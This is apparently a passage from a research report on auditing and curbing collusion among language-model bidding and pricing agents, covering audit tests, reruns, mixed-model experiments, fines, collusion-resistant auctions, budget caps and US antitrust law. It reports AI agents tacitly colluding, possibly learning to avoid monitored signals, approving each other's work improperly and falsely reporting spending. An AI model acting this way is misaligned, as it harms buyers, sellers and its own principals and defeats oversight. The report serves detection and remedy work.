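The test is harder to use when bidders are buying, because a supplier's costs can't be below zero but the value of an item has no natural upper limit. Suppose a bid of $10 wins an ad slot half the time and a bid of $9 wins it 49% of the time. The $10 bid would make sense only if the slot were worth at least $59 to the bidder. An auditor needs other evidence to rule out such a value.

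To detect buyers who hold their bids down, the auditor has to check whether slightly higher bids would have been more profitable. This requires an assumption about the buyers' minimum profit margin. Competition could explain the $7.70 tie only if the item was worth no more than $7.72, a margin of about 0.3%. If the auditor can safely assume a margin of at least 2.5%, the test rules out competition as an explanation for the tie.

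Detecting cartels that take turns winning requires a different screen. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, chance largely decides which of two nearly equal bids wins, so the two groups should have had similar amounts of recent work. If the narrow winners consistently had less, they may have been taking turns. A simple check for alternating winners would also flag honest firms that bid less aggressively when they are busy. Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers could also help with advertising agents, which may bid lower after a win because they have less of their budget left.

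A screen can stop detecting collusion once bidders know about it. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified 242 Japanese firms that failed a test for bid rigging and told a random subset of them how the test worked and that they had failed. Those firms then passed, but other evidence suggests that they kept colluding.

Researchers have also trained machine-learning classifiers on procurement data. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) considers it reasonable to assume that an auctioneer could obtain a classifier that identifies colluders. But there appear to be no confirmed cases of collusion between language model bidders in real auctions to train such a classifier on.

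### Prompts, logs and reruns

An auditor with access to an agent can return it to an earlier round, change what its rival did, and see how it responds, which is impossible with a human bidder. Eschenbaum and Meylahn developed a version of this test for pricing algorithms that have finished learning. For every possible pair of prices in the previous round, the auditor records the prices the algorithms would choose next.

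Two sellers with three possible prices can set nine pairs of prices. In one competitive example, all nine pairs lead straight to both sellers charging the low price, and they stay there. In a collusive example, both sellers normally charge the high price. If either departs from it, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. The seven pairs other than both high and both low all lead through this price war.

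Eschenbaum and Meylahn therefore look for a bottleneck, a single situation that most paths back to normal have to pass through. In 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, the strength of the bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with the collusion index. In the most collusive pairs, nearly every path went through a single situation. An auditor can find the bottleneck without knowing costs, demand or the competitive price.

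The test misses sellers that would respond to undercutting by keeping prices low forever, because no path on their map leads back to the high price. A bottleneck can also arise by accident, since an algorithm may respond arbitrarily to situations it rarely encountered in training. The paper states that its screen "is not a finding of collusion".

An auditor cannot map how a language model bids after every possible history. If two bidders can each place 100 different bids and the prompt shows the last ten rounds, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories, even before counting the agent's notes. The auditor would have to choose a few revealing situations and run each one many times, because the model's bids vary.

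For example, the auditor could take a saved prompt from a run in which both agents bid $7.70 for a $10 item, and change the rival's last bid to $7.80 or $9. A competing agent should try to outbid the rival by as little as possible, as long as that is still profitable. An agent enforcing a low price might bid much more than it needs to for a few rounds, then return to $7.70 once the rival does. Either agent might raise its bid in the next round, so the auditor would have to continue each run for several rounds to tell them apart.

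An auditor could also test for coordination by changing an agent's partner. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched collusive sellers with partners from other training runs, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. With language models, the auditor could give one agent the notes and bid history from a different run. Low bids should then become less common if they depend on a shared past. If they continue, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or a habit such as shading.

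Reruns would also help with regret audits. A company may not have recorded how likely its agent was to place each bid, but an auditor can estimate this by running the saved prompt a hundred times.

An auditor who had the prompts would know the item's value and the principal's goal and limits, and could apply the right regret measure to a value maximizer. The prompts may also reveal an innocent reason for correlated bids, such as identical instructions from a shared software supplier. Logs record which rival bids the agent saw and whether it exchanged messages, and these records are stronger evidence than the agent's written reasons for its bids.

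Testing an agent has limits too. Hartline and colleagues point out that a test can cover only a small share of the inputs a pricing algorithm may meet, and that a firm could hide collusion from testers, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. The auditor also has to confirm that the model, prompt and settings match those used in the market. If the developer has updated the model since the bids were placed, the reruns may reflect the behavior of a different bidder.

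| Test | Data needed | What it can detect | What it can mistake for collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-level test | One bidder's bids or profits, the item's value, the bidder's goal | Bids below the competitive benchmark | Return targets, tight budgets, habitual shading |
| Regret audit | Bids and outcomes, a range of plausible values, and either rivals' bids or the chance of each bid | A bidder that consistently passed up more profitable bids | Poor bidding, faithful value maximizers |
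| Pairwise correlation | All bids and the information that bidders shared | Bids that move together | Shared information, one operator with several accounts |
| Counting decision-makers | All bids, with ownership or agency records | Fewer independent bidders than there seem to be | Lawful common control, if the auditor treats concentration as proof |
| Procurement screens | All bids in many auctions, limits on costs or values, recent wins | Isolated winning bids, turn-taking | Mistaken beliefs about rivals' bids |
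| Reruns of an agent | A working copy with its original prompt, notes and settings | Bids that depend on what a rival did, including punishment | Ordinary competitive responses, odd replies to unfamiliar situations |
| Prompts and logs | Full records from each agent | Messages between rivals, shared instructions, false values or budgets | Remarks about rivals that had no effect on bids |

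## Tests of remedies

Researchers have tested most remedies for coordination on language models that act as sellers and choose prices or quantities. Few tests involve bidding, so it is often a guess whether a remedy would work on bidding agents. Remedies can also do harm, either by making an agent compete so hard that it costs its principal money or by penalizing a bidder for low bids when it is only keeping to its return target.

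### Mixing different agents

If agents coordinate because they think alike, a market with different agents should be more competitive. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two copies of an open DeepSeek model set prices for up to 1,000 rounds. In the basic pairing, both prompts gave future profit a high weight (a δ of 0.95), and both sellers saw each other's recent prices. The researchers then changed one seller and ran each pairing ten times.

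| Change to one seller | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.801 | 22% |
| Told to consider only current profit | 1.619 | 10% |
| Not shown its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| Uses a model less than half the size | 1.775 | 21% |

Theory suggests that hiding past prices should help because it makes cheating harder to notice. For two bidders who split an item at a low price, the paper's condition for sustaining collusion reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ), where δ is the discount factor and ρ is the chance that a rival notices cheating. If cheating is certain to be noticed, δ must be at least 0.5, as in the ordinary patience condition. If ρ is 0.25, δ must be at least 0.8.

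The smaller model did not make the market more competitive. Prices took more than twice as long to settle, but in the run the paper describes in detail, the smaller model gradually learned to follow the larger one. A difference in ability can thus help sellers coordinate by making one of them the leader.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested mixing models on a larger scale, again with sellers that set prices. Each market had four sellers, which used cheap models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows average profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the joint monopoly level.

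| Sellers | Share of the monopoly gain | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 2 |
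| One of each | 2% | 5 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because they priced too high and lost customers, not because they competed hard. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. A regulator that judged a remedy by profits alone could count such a market as a success.

Mixed markets averaged 31% of the monopoly gain and uniform markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of models mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped responding to their rivals and prices settled. Markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices because they started higher. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market.

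The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The changes that lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiment gave the sellers different goals or information, which removed a reason to keep prices high or a way to detect cheating. Lee kept goals and information the same and varied only the model. When Keppo and colleagues varied only the model, by pairing a large one with a small one, they found no benefit either. The studies also differ in the number of sellers and in when runs ended. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, while Lee ran every market to the end because stopping early could have biased the comparison.

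Differences between sellers may lower prices but still leave them well above the competitive level. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5-mini, prices were 57% above that level for matched sellers, 36% above when one seller cared only about current profit, and 42% above when one seller could not see its rival's prices.

These results may not carry over to bidding. In both pricing markets, a seller can ignore its rivals because it keeps most of its customers even when it charges a few cents more. In a single-item auction, a bidder that offers a cent less than its rival wins nothing. The closest auction evidence comes from Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, where mixing GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers did not clearly help buyers. A higher sampling temperature removed the correlation that Xu and colleagues found between bids from copies of one model, but that correlation was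 already too small to cost a seller much.

### Instructions and penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added this instruction to the prompts of two GPT-5-mini sellers, without explaining how to follow it. The average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, which is below the competitive price of 1.47 and just above the cost of 1. The demand formula implies that each seller earned about a tenth of its competitive profit at that price. Customers would benefit, but agents that give up most of their principals' profit are not doing what their principals asked.

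A written ban had almost no effect in another market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms choose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one product more cheaply, and both could charge more if each largely withdrew from the other's product. The researchers scored from 0 to 4 how far the firms divided the market beyond the one-shot equilibrium. They ran each condition 90 times across six pairings of models.

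| Condition | Runs with severe market division | Average score | Average score for two GPT-5 Mini firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50.0% | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 | 3.60 |
| Outside enforcement | 5.6% | 1.82 | 2.07 |

Under outside enforcement, ordinary software checked each round's public output figures against fixed thresholds. A firm that crossed them received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and in the worst cases a suspension. The firm could earn back its good standing. The software issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions over the 90 runs.

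The paper states the condition for deterrence as

p · S ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the rule-breaking leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from dividing the market. If dividing the market adds $100 a round and the software catches it a quarter of the time, the expected penalty must be at least $400.

The drop from 50% to 5.6% is large, but the software penalized the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score the runs. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid those signs while restricting competition in another way. Total profit fell by 16%, which is some evidence against this, although fines may account for part of that fall. The firms also received a notice every round about what the software monitored, where they stood and how to recover. The experiment had no condition with notices but no fines,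 so the notices may have caused some of the drop in market division.

Both studies included GPT-5 mini models, but the instruction made them compete too hard in one and divide the market more in the other. The type of market may explain the difference. The obvious way for a seller to comply with an instruction not to collude on price is to cut its price. A firm told not to divide a market still has an honest reason to specialize in the product it makes more cheaply, and may not recognize that the ban covers its conduct. The prompts also differed, so their wording could be the cause instead.

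Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a warning with two other remedies. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices in the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues used, with seven runs per condition. These are the results for the prompt that produced the higher prices:

| Remedy | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
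| None | 1.730 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.582 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.508 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

To apply the expected damages, software subtracted from each seller's profit the chance of detection multiplied by the seller's accumulated overcharge. The agents saw only the lower profit, and their plans showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Penalties may therefore work even when an agent doesn't understand them. The third seller drew its prices at random around 1.47, so it was not trying to undercut anyone. With so few runs, the difference between the warning and the damages could be due to chance.

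Ordinary prompt wording was at least as effective as these two remedies. Garra's other prompt, which included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, produced an average price of 1.398 with no remedy. Fish and colleagues' auctions used a similar hint for bidders, that higher bids win more often, and agents given that hint earned almost no profit. Because the principal writes the prompt, it would have little reason to include the hint unless a regulator or the auction's rules required it, and an outsider could not easily check that the hint was there.

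Penalties may also come too late to work. *Sticky Collusion* also tested agents that had to check each other's work. Most pairs that had learned to approve work improperly kept doing so even after they began losing points for each improper approval.

Warnings have been tested in only one auction, Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, where announcing oversight lowered the price but had almost no effect once a manager had threatened the sellers. Nobody appears to have fined language model bidders for low bids. Fines would require a competitive benchmark for each bidder. Otherwise an advertiser that bids low to meet its return target would look like an offender, and a fine would push it further from that target. Suspending a bidder in a two-bidder auction would leave the seller with no competition.

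### An auction that doubts some of its bidders

A seller that suspects some bidders of colluding but can't prove it could limit their influence on the price. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) presents an auction that does this. An earlier title called the auction collusion-proof. The auction sells several identical items to bidders who each want one. A classifier, software trained to sort cases into groups, first labels each bidder as honest or colluding.

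Suppose there are three items. The bidders labelled honest bid $10, $9, $7, $4 and $2, and those labelled as colluders bid $8 and $6. The auction proceeds as follows:

1. It sets aside as many of the top honest bids as there are items ($10, $9 and $7) and looks at the others ($4 and $2).
2. It can stop there and set a price of at least $4. Or it can also look at the $7 bid, in which case that bidder can't win and the price must be at least $7. It chooses whichever option should produce more total value, given what it expects about the bids it hasn't seen.
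3. Suppose it continues and sets a price of $7. The honest bidders at $10 and $9 each buy an item for $7.
4. The remaining item goes to the group labelled as colluders, at the same price. The bidder at $8 buys it.

If every label is correct, every bidder does best by bidding its true value, even if the colluders share information and pay each other. The bidder at $9 can't lower the price, because the auction didn't use its bid to set the price. If it bid low enough for the auction to use its bid, the price would be at least that bid and the bidder would not win. The colluders' bids never affect the price, and they compete only for items the honest group leaves.

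If the classifier labels a colluder as honest, that bidder can bid low to pull the price down. But with three items, the price can't fall below the fourth-highest bid from the truly honest bidders, so here it stays at $4 or more. If the classifier labels an honest bidder as a colluder, that bidder has to wait for leftover items and compete for them with real colluders, who may bid above their values to win more.

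The paper's bound on lost value grows with the number of falsely accused bidders multiplied by how far the highest value among them is expected to exceed the minimum price. Missed colluders don't increase the bound, so a seller should prefer a classifier that misses some colluders over one that accuses honest bidders. Honest bidders still do best by bidding truthfully, whatever mistakes the classifier makes.

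Kudva and colleagues simulated 110 bidders competing for ten items. When 90% of them colluded and values were spread evenly, revenue in a standard auction, where all winners pay the highest losing bid, fell to 49% of its level without collusion. The new auction kept at least 93% with a perfect classifier. With a classifier that labelled bidders at random, like a coin toss, revenue, total value and the honest bidders' share of value all stayed at 80% or more of their normal levels, however many bidders colluded. This minimum fell to 57% when values were more unequal. Much of the protection therefore comes from the auction's rules rather than from correctly identifying colluders.

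Kudva and colleagues did not use language models, and their colluders form a single coalition with an explicit plan. Their auction needs honest bids to set the price, so it would not help in a market like Fish and colleagues', where the only two bidders both bid low. Language models could also cause many false accusations of collusion, because agents that share a habit of bidding below their true value may look like a coalition. And if the classifier learns from past auctions, a bidder may change its current bids to get a better label in later auctions, which the proof for a single auction does not cover.

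### Format, feedback, minimum prices and more bidders

A seller can also change the auction for everyone without having to decide who is colluding. The evidence for changing the payment rule is mixed. Second-price auctions ended low bidding between Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners, but in Rawat's simulations they raised less revenue than first-price auctions when bidders were managing budgets. GPT-4o also bids too low in second-price auctions, though using a rising price mostly corrected this. A rising price addresses confusion, which may cause low bids more often than collusion does, but it also lets bidders watch each other.

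Sellers have even less guidance about what feedback to give bidders. Revealing the winning bid helped Q-learners without memory compete, but it helped those with memory keep bids low. Keppo and colleagues' results favour hiding rivals' past prices from at least one side, but they cover only price-setting. Hiding everything could also increase honest mistakes, because bidders need some feedback to learn what a win costs.

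A minimum price works whatever the cause of the low bids, provided the seller knows roughly what the item is worth. Suppose two agents value an item equally, at either $10 or $5 with equal probability, and always bid 77% of value. The seller collects $5.78 on average. If the agents raise their bids to meet a minimum of $4.90, the average rises to $6.30. With a minimum of $9, only the $10 items sell, and the average falls to $4.50. Agents looking for a shared low bid might also settle on the minimum. If both bid $4.90 for every item, the seller would collect less than with no minimum.

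Adding bidders is the remedy with the broadest support. Bidders must be more patient to sustain coordination when there are more of them. Adding bidders also increased revenue in Rawat's auctions and was associated with lower payouts in Tolety's Dutch auctions. But the pricing evidence from language models shows that adding one or two competitors may not be enough. Keppo and colleagues compared all their prices with the competitive price for two sellers. This understates how far prices exceed the competitive level in larger markets, where that level is lower. The table below recalculates the gap from their demand formula.

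| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.31 | 15% |

Adding a third seller pushed prices further above the competitive level, and with four sellers prices were as far above it as with two. With five, prices never settled, so the figure is the average of the lowest price in the last round. Garra's random third seller had a much stronger effect, perhaps because it ignored what the others did. In an ad auction, several newcomers that hire the same agency may add only one independent bidder.

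### Spending safeguards outside the model

Budgets are easier to protect than competition, because software can enforce a spending limit whatever the agent's reason for trying to exceed it. A simple design checks each bid the language model proposes before it reaches the auction, and rejects the bid if it exceeds the remaining budget. Numerical autobidders already have such a cap, and the Kuaishou system HOBA keeps GPT-4o's bid limits within a fixed range.

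The check has to count money that the agent might still owe. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget has spent $940 and wants to place 20 bids of $10 in separate first-price auctions. Each bid is affordable by itself, but if all 20 win, the agent will have spent $1,140. A hard cap would allow only six of the bids at once. This protects the principal, but the agent misses some purchases it could have afforded, since most of the 20 bids might have lost anyway.

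A return target is harder to enforce because the agent pays for a click now, while the sale may come days later or not at all. Software could refuse any bid above the click's forecast sales divided by the target. But this would stop the agent from balancing an expensive click against cheap ones, and it would only work if the forecasts were right.

A cap doesn't prevent false reports, so the principal also needs a spending record that the agent can't write or edit, such as the auction's billing data. Other software can compare this record with the agent's report every day and put the true balance in each new prompt. Guo and colleagues' broken-file tests suggest also including a place on the report form to state that the billing record failed to load.

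The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had both kinds of safeguard, although it concerned production rather than spending. Software outside the models enforced each firm's capacity limit. If a firm planned to produce more than it could, the software prompted it to try again and eventually imposed the limit. A separate log recorded every case, the evidence for it and the penalty, and nobody could alter earlier entries. But the capacity limit applied in all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect, and the researchers did not test whether the log would expose a false report.

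A direct test for bidders would run the same agent with and without a spending cap, and with and without its true balance in the prompt. It should count attempts to overspend as well as actual overspending, because even if the cap blocks all overspending, frequent attempts would be a warning about the agent's other decisions. Neither safeguard would stop an agent from revealing its budget to a seller or spending it all on clicks worth less than they cost.

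### What US law can reach

The main US law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Firms that watch each other and independently arrive at the same price have made no agreement, and US courts do not treat this alone as illegal. Criminal cases are even harder to prove because, according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, prosecutors have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the conspirators knowingly agreed to fix prices.

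Prosecutors may find no such evidence when two agents tie at $7.70 for a $10 item. Each firm wrote its own prompt and asked its agent only for profit, and the agents exchanged no messages. Xu and colleagues point out that two firms may not even know their agents' bids are linked.

The remarks by Daniel Glad of the Justice Department in May 2026 did not change this rule. He argued that algorithmic collusion can lead to criminal charges on "the right record". Such a record could include an understanding between competitors, according to National Law Review's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability* (2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*, the companies most clearly at risk are those that use pricing software knowing that it relies on nonpublic data to set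 prices for competitors.

Glad's line that "'The model did it' is not compliance" makes most sense in that light. A company can't excuse its decision to pool data with rivals by blaming the software that used the data. He attributed intent to the people who decided to contribute to a system and rely on it. His line does not imply that low bids by two separate agents are a crime.

A shared language model could blur the distinction. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that Glad asked what counts as an agreement when many AI providers train on their users' inputs by default, which might make the model a "hub" that connects competitors. He stressed that he was not announcing a legal theory. For bidders, this risk is clearest when an agency uses a single agent that reads the budgets and values of several rival clients. The risk is much lower when two firms use the same model under separate accounts and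 it isn't trained on their data.

Investigators may also find it easier to prove an agreement when software is involved, because they can examine prompts, logs and changes to settings, and engineers can report what they see. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in January 2026 for information that led to bid-rigging charges in online auctions of used vehicles. If a company keeps full logs of its bidding agent, they could be used against it, but they may also be its best proof that the agent acted alone.

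California has gone further than federal law on shared algorithms. Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any method used by two or more persons that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, and it prohibits coercing another firm to adopt its recommendations. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under the state's antitrust law, because the complaint has to describe facts that make an agreement plausible but doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently.

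The California law applies less clearly to bids than to posted prices. An agency that used rival clients' data to set all their bids would be an obvious target. Two advertisers that separately ran the same model on public auction results might also meet the definition of a shared algorithm, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.
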